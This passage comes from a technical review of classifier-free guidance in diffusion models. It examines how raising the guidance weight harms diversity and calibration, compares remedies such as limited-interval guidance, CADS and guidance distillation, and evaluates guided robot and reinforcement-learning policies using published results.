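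Sadat and colleagues describe the goal of guidance as increasing the distance between the two predictions, since Δ is the gradient of half the square of that distance with respect to the conditional prediction. Guidance is then one step of gradient ascent on a quantity with no maximum, which is why they limit the size of the step. But the same identity holds for the difference between any two vectors, so it doesn't show that the whole sampling run maximizes the distance. It only explains why nothing in the formula stops the distance from growing.

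Controlling length does not make extrapolation safe, because a prediction of normal length can be just as far from the data if it points in the wrong direction. When Jin and colleagues removed the 60° limit from ADG at γ = 8, ImageReward fell from 0.97 to −0.78 and FID rose from 16.7 to 28.6, although the length stayed within its bound of √2. Maleki and Pourmoazemi list a related failure in which guidance for one attribute of a picture disrupts others. They suggest varying the weight over time or restricting the guidance term to directions linked to the requested attribute.

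The repairs also don't bring samples closer to the data by every measure. ADG's best FID in the COCO test was 16.6, the same as the best for ordinary guidance. APG reached its best FID, 16.1, at γ = 15, where its ImageReward had fallen well below its peak. APG has three settings besides the weight, and Sadat and colleagues used values from 2.5 to 15 for one of them, the radius, depending on the model. Jin and colleagues describe ADG as a heuristic that has no formal guarantees and is designed only for latents. Neither method targets a known distribution, so even a picture with natural colours may come from a distribution that differs from both p(x|c) and its tilted version.

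## Loss of diversity and calibration

Every picture from a guided model can look natural and match its caption while the pictures as a group are too much alike. The effect shows up when FID and the Inception Score are followed together over a range of weights. In 2022, Ho and Salimans did this for two ImageNet models, generating 50,000 images at each weight. The 64 × 64 model below trained with 10% of its labels dropped, and the 128 × 128 model used 256 sampling steps:

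| γ | FID, 64 × 64 | Inception Score, 64 × 64 | FID, 128 × 128 | Inception Score, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.2 | 2.04 | 78.9 | 3.03 | 132.5 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1.4 | 4.30 | 106.2 | 2.49 | 183.4 |
| 1.5 | 5.74 | 119.3 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 1.6 | 7.19 | 131.1 | 3.76 | 228.8 |
| 1.7 | 8.62 | 141.8 | 4.67 | 249.3 |
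| 1.8 | 10.08 | 151.6 | 5.74 | 268.0 |
| 1.9 | 11.41 | 161.0 | 6.80 | 283.4 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 4 | 24.83 | 250.4 | 19.77 | 407.4 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

Both models reach their best FID with very little guidance, which may help by correcting some of their errors. FID then worsens with every increase in γ, while the Inception Score keeps rising. For the larger images, FID at γ = 2 is about the same as without guidance, but the Inception Score is more than three times as high. Coarse steps do not explain the worsening FID, because quadrupling the number of steps to 1,024 only changed FID at γ = 5 from 21.53 to 21.45.

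Ho and Salimans give no Inception Score for real photographs. Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, measured it at 256 × 256 pixels with 10,000 images from each source, and compared it with guided samples from DiT-XL/2, a later ImageNet model:

| Source | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, training set | 4.12 | 332 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Real photographs, evaluation set | 4.86 | 236 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
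| DiT-XL/2 at γ = 5 | 20.83 | 488 | 0.92 | 0.32 |

The guided samples beat real photographs on Inception Score and precision but do far worse on FID and recall. The training photographs probably score higher than the evaluation ones because Inception was trained on them. The Inception Score of 421 in the 128 × 128 sweep is also above the scores of both sets of real photographs. The image sizes differ, but shrinking a photograph removes detail that a classifier uses, so real images at 128 × 128 would probably score even lower.

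### Why the Inception Score keeps rising

If the generated pictures are spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the Inception Score is approximately 1,000 × e^(−H), where H is the classifier's average uncertainty about a picture's label, in nats. The score can then rise only if the classifier becomes more confident. In the 128 × 128 sweep, H falls from about 2.5 nats at γ = 1 to 0.87 at γ = 5. It is 1.44 for the real evaluation photographs, equivalent to about four equally likely labels per picture, and 0.72 for the guided DiT-XL/2 samples, equivalent to about two.

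Real photographs are often hard to classify. A dog may be half hidden behind a sofa, for example, and a calibrated generator would produce such images as often as they occur. If half the photographs in every class are easy, with a classifier uncertainty of 0.2 nats, and half are hard, with an uncertainty of 2 nats, their Inception Score is 333. A generator that omits the hard half scores higher, at 819.

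Guidance favours this loss of diversity because its reward, log p(c|x), is high for pictures whose label is easy to infer. A score well above that of real photographs therefore suggests that the generator has left out difficult pictures, not that its pictures are better.

### Three kinds of loss

A generator can lose diversity by producing pictures that look alike for a given prompt, by leaving out rare kinds of picture, or by producing every kind but in the wrong proportions. The last two are failures of calibration. Pictures that look alike are a failure only if the data vary more. A calibrated generator should produce nearly the same picture every time for "the flag of Japan". If 10% of "dog" pictures in the data show puppies, a calibrated generator will produce no puppies in 66% of batches of four. A generator that produced puppies half the time would be more varied than the data, but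 badly calibrated.

Outputs can be similar for reasons other than guidance. Sadat and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 fashion photographs to generate a picture of a person in a given pose. For each pose, the model's pictures were very similar, and lowering the guidance weight did not make them more varied.

Measures of variety can stay the same or even rise when guidance makes the proportions wrong. Recall may not change as long as no kind of output disappears. In the earlier example of beach pictures, the entropy of the tilted distribution is higher at γ = 2 than at γ = 1 because sandcastles have become far too common.

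### Proportions of groups

Ho and Salimans warned that reduced diversity could cause harm in applications where part of the data is already underrepresented. For example, suppose that men and women are equally common in the training pictures overall, but only 10% of the pictures captioned "nurse" show men. If the pictures differ in no other relevant way, the tilted distribution reduces the share of men to 3.6% at γ = 1.5 and 0.14% at γ = 3.

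Guidance can also enlarge a minority. A group that makes up 20% of the pictures with some caption, but only 5% of all pictures, rises to 35% of the guided samples at γ = 1.5 and 85% at γ = 3. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes a caption's pictures from the rest, so it could exaggerate stereotypes when captions describe people.

These are hypothetical numbers for a distribution that guided samplers generally miss. To test the prediction, researchers would have to generate many pictures per caption at several weights and count the groups. Neither Ho and Salimans nor Sadat and colleagues did this, and the FID and recall they report cannot replace that count.

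Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, come closer to measuring proportions. They generated coloured digits for requests that combine conditions, such as either of two colours, and used a classifier to identify each sample's attributes. They compared the entropy of these attributes with that of an ideal sampler. With a common rule that gives each alternative half of the guidance, raising γ from 1 to 2.5 made the samples less varied. Some samples mixed the alternatives, for example red and yellow into orange.

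Much of this failure comes from the rule for "or", not from the guidance weight. Averaging the gradients of log p(red|x) and log p(yellow|x) gives the gradient of log √(p(red|x) p(yellow|x)). This square root is highest when both probabilities are high. It is 0.14 for a digit that is red with probability 0.98 and yellow with probability 0.02, but 0.5 for an orange digit with probability 0.5 of each. The correct rule adds the two probabilities, which gives 1 for both digits.

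Alesiani and colleagues weight each condition by its estimated probability at every step. This kept the entropy high as γ rose, and the share of samples that satisfied a request for one of two mutually exclusive attributes increased from 77% to 98%. But entropy isn't a complete test of calibration, because a set with 90% red digits and 10% yellow ones has the same entropy as a set with the shares reversed.

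### When sampling loses variety

A diffusion model settles the layout of a picture while there is still a lot of noise, and the fine details later. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-Wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, use this to explain how guidance can reduce both kinds of variety. They analyse the deterministic sampler with exact scores. The pictures for a prompt form several Gaussian clusters of the same width, and all pictures together form one wider Gaussian centred at zero. Sampling then has three stages:

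1. **Direction shift.** At high noise, the model cannot tell the clusters apart, so its conditional prediction is close to their average, weighted by their shares. The unconditional prediction is close to zero. Guidance therefore aims at γ times the average, which favours the largest cluster.
2. **Mode separation.** As the noise falls, each sample commits to a cluster. Samples in some region around a weaker cluster still end up there at any γ, but early guidance has left fewer samples in that region.
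3. **Concentration.** At low noise, guidance pulls the samples within each cluster closer together, so their details become more alike.

A one-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the pictures matching a prompt form two very narrow clusters, 70% at +1 and 30% at −1, while all pictures together follow a standard Gaussian. At high noise, the conditional prediction is about 0.4. At γ = 3, the guided prediction is about 1.2, beyond the larger cluster. In a numerical solution of the sampler's equation, only 11% of samples end up at −1, compared with 7% under the tilted distribution.

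If the same sampler uses γ = 1 until the standard deviation of the noise has fallen to 1, and γ = 3 after that, 27% of the samples reach the smaller cluster. Most of the loss therefore happens early, but later guidance accounts for the remaining 3 percentage points, so it is not quite neutral. Jin and colleagues describe the middle stage as neutral, but their theorem proves only that some region around the weaker cluster survives at every weight, not that the border between the clusters does not move.

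### Tests of the stages

Jin and colleagues tested the early stage of sampling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, using 50 steps and switching the guidance weight between γ = 3 and γ = 9 after the first 10. When the early weight was high, nearly all the bicycles generated for the prompt "a bike parked on a side walk" faced the same way. Lowering only the early weight gave more varied pictures. This evidence consists of sample pictures for a few prompts.

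Their test of the late stage is weaker. They started from identical noise, added small random changes after a fifth of the steps, and measured how much the finished pictures differed. The mean squared difference was 0.0103 with a constant weight of 3 and 0.0025 with weights of 3, then 1, then 5. This fits the theory, but they report results for only one prompt, and the two schedules also differ in the middle of the run.

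They also ran a larger comparison, with 16 pictures for each of 1,000 captions. Diversity here is the average squared distance between the pictures for the same caption, in the features of a neural network. They compared a constant weight with guidance in a limited interval and with a schedule that rises until the middle of the run and then falls. The average weight was 9 in each case:

| Steps | Schedule | Diversity | FID | ImageReward |
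|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Constant | 1.081 | 38.99 | 0.22 |
| 10 | Limited interval | 1.160 | 28.41 | 0.72 |
| 10 | Rising and falling | 1.223 | 30.26 | 0.93 |
| 20 | Constant | 1.201 | 29.06 | 0.82 |
| 20 | Limited interval | 1.202 | 25.39 | 0.86 |
| 20 | Rising and falling | 1.231 | 28.46 | 1.05 |

With 10 steps, the rising and falling schedule gives 13% more diversity than a constant weight. At 20 steps the gain is only 2%, and the advantage of the limited interval practically disappears. Much of the gain at 10 steps may therefore come from avoiding the failures of a high weight with few steps.

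This measure also does not show the loss that the theory is meant to explain. With 10 steps and a constant weight, diversity was 1.066 at γ = 3 and 1.081 at γ = 9, while average saturation rose from 0.28 to 0.57. Damaged pictures can differ in ways unrelated to their content, which may hide a loss of useful variety.

Moving the peak of the schedule also gave mixed support. With the peak at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the run, diversity was 1.221, 1.231, 1.196 and 1.162, respectively. The latest peak gave the least diversity, whereas the earliest should have if early guidance caused most of the loss. The latest peak also had the best FID, 27.1, compared with 31.7 for the earliest. These results support avoiding strong guidance at either end of the run, but they do not show that the early stage is the main source of the loss.

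### Guidance in a limited interval

A simple way to limit the damage is to use guidance only at intermediate noise levels. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) uses a constant weight within a chosen interval and γ = 1 elsewhere. It shows why this helps with a one-dimensional example in which the class has two clusters and the predictions are exact. At γ = 6, guidance at every noise level almost eliminated one cluster. Turning guidance off at high noise brought the cluster back, while turning guidance off at low noise made little difference.

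On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, the interval improved the FID of EDM2-XXL from 1.81 to 1.40, with guidance in only 6 of the 32 steps. The best guidance weight rose from 1.2 to 2.0. For DiT-XL/2, FID improved from 3.04 to 2.40 and the best weight rose from 1.5 to 2.5. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also measured precision and recall for the EDM2 models at weights from 1 to 4. The interval mainly improved recall and left precision almost unchanged, so it restored variety with little loss of quality in individual pictures.

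The method also saves computation. DiT-XL/2 used guidance in 75 of its 250 steps, so it needed 325 runs of the network instead of 500. In Stable Diffusion XL, raising the weight inside the interval made details clearer without changing the colours or overall composition, as expected if guidance starts only after the layout has largely settled.

The main drawback is tuning, because the interval has two ends to set and the best choice depends on the measure. For EDM2-XXL, FID was best with guidance at noise levels from 0.19 to 1.61, but FD-DINOv2 was best from 0.60 to 5.00, with a weight of 2.9. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues searched over both ends and the weight and reported the best results, so their gains are somewhat optimistic. The best interval is otherwise fairly stable, and for EDM2-S it stayed the same when they halved or doubled the number of steps.

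They also tried to find the harmful steps by switching guidance on or off one step at a time. This consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that the harm accumulates over several steps.

### Condition-annealed sampling

Sadat and colleagues leave the weight alone and blur the condition instead. Their method, condition-annealed sampling (CADS), replaces the vector y that represents the label or caption with

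$$\hat y = \sqrt{a}\,y + s\sqrt{1-a}\,n,$$

where n is fresh Gaussian noise at every step, s sets its strength, and a rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. They usually rescale the result to the mean and spread of the original vector. In their main ImageNet test, the vector was pure noise for the first tenth of the run and completely clean from the halfway point. The model therefore starts with no information about what it should draw and receives the label gradually.

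The table gives the results without CADS first and with it second:

| Task | γ | FID | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 5 | 20.83 → 9.47 | 0.32 → 0.62 | 0.92 → 0.82 |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 5 | 23.10 → 9.81 | 0.28 → 0.52 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| Captions, Stable Diffusion | 9 | 49.48 → 44.16 | 0.25 → 0.37 | 0.67 → 0.63 |
| People in a given pose | 4 | 16.36 → 7.73 | 0.02 → 0.48 | 0.90 → 0.77 |

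For ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, CADS closes about 70% of the gap in recall between guided samples and real photographs. Precision falls but stays above the 0.75 of real photographs, so at least part of the fall may come from the return of unusual pictures rather than worse quality. The share of pictures that a classifier assigns to the requested class falls only from 98% to 96%.

Combining CADS with a lower weight works better. At γ = 2.5, recall rose from 0.49 to 0.71 and FID fell from 12.72 to 5.02, close to the 4.86 of the real evaluation photographs. CADS adds almost no computation, but it has four settings. Too little noise barely increases variety, and too much damages the pictures. The best amount depends on the model and the guidance weight.

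Sadat and colleagues also tried lowering the guidance weight early in the run while keeping the label clean. At γ = 5, this raised recall only to 0.39, compared with 0.62 for CADS, and they think the extra randomness in CADS explains the gap. Their schedule started at γ = 0, where the sampler ignores the label, whereas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use γ = 1 outside their interval. The poor result is therefore not evidence against guidance in a limited interval.

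Recovering recall does not guarantee the right proportions. With a blurred condition, the early steps select a layout partly by how common it is among all pictures, not just among those that fit the prompt. In the beach example, people are 50 times as common as sandcastles among all pictures but only 6 times as common among beach pictures. If later steps could not fully correct the early choice, sandcastles would be too rare in the samples.

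## Guided policies that outperform their demonstrations

A robot's policy is a model that chooses an action in each state. A policy that imitates its demonstrations perfectly also repeats their failures, so departing from the data may be the aim. Researchers can check whether this helps by counting how often the robot succeeds, whereas FID and recall do not always show whether a picture generator that departs from its data makes better or worse pictures.

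*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether guidance can improve such a policy. Its method, CFGRL, trains a network only to imitate recorded actions, sometimes giving it a goal or a label meaning "better than average" and sometimes giving it neither. It then samples actions with γ above 1.

In the version with goals, training takes a recorded action, picks a state that the robot reached later in the same recording, and gives the network that state as the goal. By Bayes' rule, the network learns

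$$\pi(a|s,g) \propto \hat\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a,g),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the data policy, meaning the distribution of recorded actions a in state s. Q measures how likely the robot is to reach the goal g after action a if the data policy makes all later choices, with late arrivals counting for less. Guidance raises Q to the power γ. For pictures, the implied reward measures how easily one can infer the caption. Here it measures how likely the action is to lead to the goal, which is close to what the user wants.

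Suppose the recordings turn left and right equally often at a junction, and 10% of the left turns and 30% of the right turns lead to the goal. Plain goal-conditioned imitation turns right 75% of the time, because three quarters of the successful recordings did. At γ = 3, the odds of a right turn become 27 to 1, so the policy turns right 96% of the time.

### What the theorem promises

The advantage of an action is its expected future reward minus the average for that state, assuming the data policy makes all later choices. Frans and colleagues prove that multiplying the data policy by any bounded, non-negative, non-decreasing function of the advantage gives a policy at least as good as the data policy. This reweighting raises or preserves the average value of the chosen action in every state, so by a standard result in reinforcement learning, the new policy performs at least as well overall.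 Raising the function to the power of a positive guidance weight γ keeps it non-decreasing, so the theorem covers every such weight.

The theorem assumes the true advantages and a sampler that draws exactly from the reweighted policy. Guided diffusion samplers generally don't draw exactly from that policy. CFGRL has the same problem because it uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise to an action along a deterministic path.

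The theorem compares the guided policy with the data policy (γ = 0), not with plain conditional sampling (γ = 1). A second theorem in the paper makes the stronger claim that performance never falls as γ rises, but its proof has a gap. The proof relies on a lemma that requires the advantages of the policy at the lower weight, and the proof instead uses those of the data policy. The argument does show that a higher γ improves the next action if the data policy chooses every action after it, but the guided policy chooses those actions too.

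The stronger claim can fail even in a small maze with two routes. One is a shortcut that reaches the goal 60% of the time, and the other is a corridor leading to a fork, where one branch always reaches the goal and the other never does. The data policy chooses at random in both places, so the corridor succeeds half the time and the overall success rate is 55%. At γ = 1, the guided policy always takes the correct branch at the fork, which makes the corridor the better route. It enters the corridor 45% of the time and succeeds 78% of the time overall. At γ = 3, it enters the corridor only 37% of the time, because the weights still reflect the data policy's mistakes at the fork, and overall success falls to 75%. As γ grows further, success approaches 60%, which is still above the data policy's 55%, as the first theorem requires.

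### Goal-reaching without a value function

The goal-reaching tests cover 24 simulated tasks, in which robots cross mazes, move objects and solve puzzles. Seven of the tasks require the policy to work from camera images. Frans and colleagues fixed γ at 3 for all of them and trained no value function (a network that predicts future reward). The table gives the success rates in per cent for some of the tasks, with standard deviations over eight training runs, or four for the "visual" tasks:

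| Task | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-giant | 0 ± 0 | 4 ± 2 | 30 ± 10 |
| pointmaze-teleport | 0 ± 1 | 46 ± 4 | 41 ± 8 |
| antmaze-large | 5 ± 2 | 22 ± 5 | 24 ± 10 |
| humanoidmaze-medium | 2 ± 2 | 8 ± 3 | 19 ± 6 |
| visual-cube-single | 1 ± 1 | 13 ± 7 | 37 ± 9 |
| visual-cube-double | 0 ± 0 | 10 ± 4 | 7 ± 5 |
| visual-scene | 7 ± 2 | 25 ± 4 | 40 ± 8 |

When γ increased from 1 to 3, the success rate rose on 17 tasks, fell on three and stayed the same on four. The average over all 24 rose from 16.6% to 22.2%. Six of the 17 gains are larger than the two standard deviations added together. None of the three falls is that large, so they may be due to chance.

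According to the paper's text, success on pointmaze-giant and visual-cube-single is more than three times that of the strongest baseline. In the paper's table, the ratio is 7.5 for pointmaze-giant but 2.8 for visual-cube-single.

These results go beyond the first theorem, which guarantees only an improvement over γ = 0. That guarantee is weak because a policy at γ = 0 isn't conditioned on the goal. Guidance is useful here because it improves on γ = 1, and the experiments are better evidence of that than the theory is.

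Frans and colleagues also tested a two-level policy on the 17 tasks without images. The upper level proposes an intermediate state, the lower level chooses actions to reach it, and guidance applies to both. With guidance, success rose on 15 tasks, and the average gain across all 17 was 13 percentage points. Success on humanoidmaze-medium rose from 23% to 64%. Success on pointmaze-large fell from 75% ± 6 to 57% ± 8, the clearest drop in the goal-reaching tests.

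The simulator supplied a clean description of each goal, such as its coordinates in the maze, so the tests don't show how well guidance works when the robot must also learn to represent its goals. Frans and colleagues varied γ on the 17 tasks without images. Success generally rose with γ but sometimes declined beyond a certain point. They suggest this was probably because the policy had moved too far from the data. In the maze with the fork, however, more guidance hurts even though every action is in the data and every probability is exact.

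### Tests with a learned value function

Many tasks have rewards that can't be expressed as reaching a goal. For these, Frans and colleagues trained a value function on the recordings and used it to label each recorded action as better than average or not. They then trained the policy to imitate the actions both with and without the label, and conditioned on "better than average" when sampling.

CFGRL was compared with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a common method that also imitates recorded actions but gives more weight in training to those with high advantages. Both methods used the same value function. AWR fixes the strength of its preference for high-advantage actions during training, whereas CFGRL can change γ without retraining.

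CFGRL scored higher than AWR on eight of nine tasks from ExORL, a benchmark with data from an exploring agent. On walker-stand, for example, it scored 782 ± 8 against AWR's 603 ± 8. On nine tasks from OGBench, which also supplied the goal-reaching tests, CFGRL scored higher on four, lower on four and the same on one. On antmaze-large, it scored 20 ± 9 against AWR's 50 ± 9.

These comparisons are between two training methods, and some of the difference does not come from guidance. CFGRL's largest gains on OGBench were on pointmaze-teleport, from 3 to 57, and pointmaze-large, from 70 to 100. The chosen weight for both was γ = 1, which is plain conditional sampling.

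The best weight was between 1 and 3 on OGBench. On ExORL it was 3 for three tasks, 10 for two and 30 for four, although the main text lists only weights up to 3 among those tried. Frans and colleagues report that AWR stopped improving when its own strength setting reached about 10, while CFGRL kept improving beyond that.

### A label that should make the weight irrelevant

With a yes-or-no label, performance should not depend on γ at all if the predictions and the sampler are exact. In a given state, an action is either better than average or it isn't, so the probability of the label given the action is one or zero, and raising it to a positive power changes nothing. The tilted distribution is therefore the same at every γ above zero: the data policy restricted to better-than-average actions. Yet on four tasks the best weight was 30. (The puzzle does not arise for goals, because the chance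 of reaching a goal takes values between zero and one.)

Chidambaram and colleagues proved that guidance pushes samples towards the edge of a class when the classes are separate. One explanation is that the same effect occurs here, where it would drive actions away from worse-than-average ones.

A one-dimensional example shows how strong this push can be. Suppose the recorded actions follow a standard Gaussian and those above zero are better than average. For every positive γ, the tilted distribution is the right half of the Gaussian, with a median of 0.67. Solving the deterministic sampler's equation numerically with exact scores gives a median of 0.67 at γ = 1 and about 1.38 at γ = 3, which only 8% of the recorded actions exceed.

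Whether the push helps depends on how the advantage varies among actions with the same label, which the label doesn't record. If the advantage keeps rising to the right, the actions at γ = 3 are better than those at γ = 1. If it peaks at 0.7 and then declines while staying positive, the labels and guided actions are the same, but guidance now makes the actions worse. This could explain why high weights help on some tasks and hurt on others.

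Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026) prove in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* that, with exact scores, guided samples almost always stay close to the range of the target distribution. Guidance by itself therefore tends to produce extreme versions of recorded actions rather than actions unlike any in the recordings. At high guidance weights, errors in the network remove this protection.

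Those errors are another possible explanation. A network cannot represent a perfectly sharp border between good and bad actions, and errors in the value function blur it further. If the network in effect gives one action a 90% chance of being better than average and another 60%, the tilt does depend on γ, favouring the first action by a factor of 1.5 at γ = 1 and 3.4 at γ = 3. Higher weights then select actions that are more clearly good and remove bad ones that the learned policy wrongly includes.

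An ablation supports this second account. Frans and colleagues compared one network that handles all the labels with separate networks for each. The shared network generally worked better and kept improving at higher weights. They suggest this is probably because both predictions rely on the same internal representations. If the predictions were exact, the two designs would give identical policies, so how the network generalizes must matter. The ablation does not rule out the push towards the edge, which may also contribute.

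One could separate the two effects by drawing many actions from the unlabelled policy and keeping only those that the value function rates above average. This samples the tilted distribution without guidance, up to any errors in the unlabelled policy. If these actions do better than those sampled at γ = 1, errors in the labelled policy are lowering its performance. If actions sampled at high guidance weights do better still, the extra gain comes from overshooting the tilted distribution.

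### Guidance in other agents

Researchers had already used guidance to make agents follow instructions. *STEVE-1* (2023) used it for an agent that follows text instructions in Minecraft. *GATS* (Żołna, Cabi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a simulated robot arm that pushes blocks around a table in response to commands such as moving the blue triangle to a corner. The model outputs actions as discrete tokens, so it can sample each tilted token distribution exactly. It makes the reference prediction without the instruction, which was hidden 2% of the time during training.

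At γ = 1.5, the only guided setting reported, success over 500 episodes changed as follows:

| Agent | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Built on an image model | 83.2% | 89.0% |
| Built on a video model | 73.6% | 76.8% |
| Built on a video model with extra training | 75.0% | 75.6% |

Żołna and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but with 500 episodes per setting, only the 5.8-point gain is clearly larger than chance variation. The 3.2-point gain is about 1.2 standard errors.

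Later work on robots uses the advantage label more cautiously. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions and also receives a yes-or-no advantage label. The push towards the edge matters here because, the paper warns, high guidance weights can drive actions to the corners of their range and make the robot behave aggressively. Instead of relying on γ, the method adjusts how large an advantage must be to earn the label. A stricter label changes the target itself, so it avoids the puzzle above. *DistAL* (2026) also uses a threshold for the label but still samples with γ above 1.

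Guidance can also supply new demonstrations. *ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) steers a robot with a learned model of how the scene will change, rather than with the difference between two policy predictions, and then trains the policy on the successful runs. It guides only when the robot has drifted moderately from the demonstrations, because the learned model's gradients become unreliable far from its training data. Success on four manipulation tasks rose to between 1.3 and 7.7 times that of the original policy, and guided runs were better training data than the same amount of unguided ones.

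### Guidance inside reinforcement learning

In all these cases, the policy that guidance modifies came from imitation. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, put guidance into PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which a policy tries actions and training makes the rewarding ones more probable. The reference is the same policy without its view of the current state, which amounts to a default distribution over actions. The guided policy is

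$$\pi_\gamma(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi(a|s)^{\gamma}\,\pi(a)^{1-\gamma}.$$

PPO adjusts the network's parameters using the gradient of log π_γ(a|s), multiplied by the action's advantage. The constant Z(s) also depends on the parameters, but its contribution cancels because it is the same for every action in a state and the advantages in a state average to zero under the acting policy. This leaves γ times the gradient for the ordinary policy plus 1 − γ times the gradient for the default one. When γ is above 1, the second factor is negative, so training makes the default policy less likely to choose rewarding actions.

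Qi and colleagues trained with a weight of γ = 1.1 and then varied it in testing. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and the maximum reward is 500, the policy after 100,000 training steps scored 338 ± 96 at γ = 1 and 459 ± 66 at γ = 20. Ordinary PPO scored 271 ± 81. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs. After 500,000 steps, PPO scored 488, and the guided policy scored the full 500 at every weight from 2 to 20.

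Much of this gain may come from less random sampling. CartPole has two actions, pushing left and right. If the default policy chooses them equally often, its probabilities cancel out, and guidance at γ = 20 is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.05.

The robot simulations are a better test, because there the policy is a Gaussian and guidance moves its centre without changing its spread. If the default torque on a joint is 0.1 and the policy's usual choice in some state is 0.5, then γ = 1.5 moves the centre to 0.7. The rewards after a million training steps were:

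| Task | Ordinary PPO | γ = 1 | γ = 1.1 | γ = 1.2 | γ = 1.3 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,847 | 2,220 | 2,189 | 2,108 | 1,958 | 1,650 |
| Hopper | 2,143 | 1,604 | 1,880 | 2,049 | 2,162 | 1,975 |
| Humanoid | 661 | 614 | 669 | 657 | 587 | 512 |
| InvertedPendulum | 865 | 836 | 906 | 959 | 990 | 995 |
| Pusher | −55.8 | −48.1 | −49.5 | −49.9 | −52.1 | −55.3 |
| Walker2d | 3,056 | 2,296 | 3,270 | 3,509 | 2,820 | 2,254 |

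On most of these tasks, performance peaks at a weight between 1 and 1.3. The increase from γ = 1 to 1.1 is weak evidence for guidance, because training optimized the policy at 1.1, and sampling at γ = 1 removes a part that training relied on. Ordinary PPO is a fairer comparison. Qi and colleagues report that the best weight outperforms PPO on every task, but they chose that weight after seeing the results, and the confidence intervals overlap on all six tasks. For Hopper, the best guided result is 2,162 ± 1,123, compared with 2,143 ± 310 for PPO.

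## Guidance set by default or trained into the model

Users of an image generator can get guided output without choosing a guidance weight. The software may supply a default weight, or training may have built guidance into the network, in which case sampling at γ = 1 does not turn the guidance off.

### Default weights

The example code in the model card for *FLUX.1 dev*, an open text-to-image generator from Black Forest Labs, sets `guidance_scale` to 3.5. The card for the company's related model, *FLUX.1 Krea dev*, uses 4.5. Anyone who copies this code gets guided images, but the setting is visible and easy to change. It is unclear from the numbers alone whether plain conditional sampling would be 0 or 1, so 3.5 could mean γ = 3.5 or γ = 4.5. Backour and colleagues cite a higher published weight, 7.5, for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

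Developers have good reason to supply a weight, because unguided output can be very poor. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Guidance raised the model's score from 0.24 to 0.63, and from 0.12 to 0.59 on a test of legible writing in pictures.

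All of this concerns open models. It doesn't reveal what weights closed image services use or whether their users can see them.

The evidence of routine use is even weaker for language models. Sanchez et al. and Mu et al. added guidance to existing models as an experiment, which doesn't show that any widely used chatbot applies it by default. The documentation of verl-omni, a library for training generative models, compares reinforcement learning for language and image models and lists guidance as "not applicable" for language models. But this describes only one library's training setup and doesn't show whether companies use guidance when they serve a model.

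### Guidance distillation

Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, did away with the second run that guidance needs at every step by training a new network, the student, to reproduce the guided predictions of the original model, the teacher. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a training image, add noise to it, and draw a guidance weight at random from a chosen range.
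2. Run the teacher with and without the label, and combine its two predictions using that weight.
3. Give the student the noisy image, the label and the weight, and adjust it to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the teacher's guided one.

The student then needs only one run per step at any weight in the range. In a second stage, a new student learns to cover two sampling steps in one, and each repeat of this stage halves the number of steps again.

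The table compares a teacher that takes 1,024 steps with a student that takes 16, for ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels:

| γ | FID, teacher | FID, student | Inception Score, teacher | Inception Score, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 2.44 | 44.8 | 52.5 |
| 1.3 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| 2 | 9.84 | 9.99 | 139.5 | 139.1 |
| 5 | 23.94 | 26.53 | 224.7 | 204.1 |

The student reproduces both the benefits and the drawbacks of guidance. Its FID gets much worse at high guidance weights, as the teacher's does, so the loss of calibration carries over.

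This student trained on weights from γ = 1 to γ = 5, so a user can still get plain conditional samples from it by setting γ = 1. Meng and colleagues trained their Stable Diffusion student only on weights from γ = 3 to γ = 15, because they saw no clear use for weights outside the range people normally choose. That range excludes γ = 1, so nothing in the training ensures that the student would produce plain conditional samples at that weight.

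Other students don't receive the weight at all. According to *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* (2024), existing methods for Stable Diffusion either gave the student the weight as an input or discarded it. Suppose a student learns from a teacher at a fixed γ = 3. A single run of the student, with no guidance applied, then gives the teacher's prediction at γ = 3. If a user applies guidance on top, the two weights multiply:

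$$\gamma'\left[\gamma\,\epsilon_c + (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_u\right] + (1-\gamma')\,\epsilon_u = \gamma\gamma'\,\epsilon_c + (1-\gamma\gamma')\,\epsilon_u,$$

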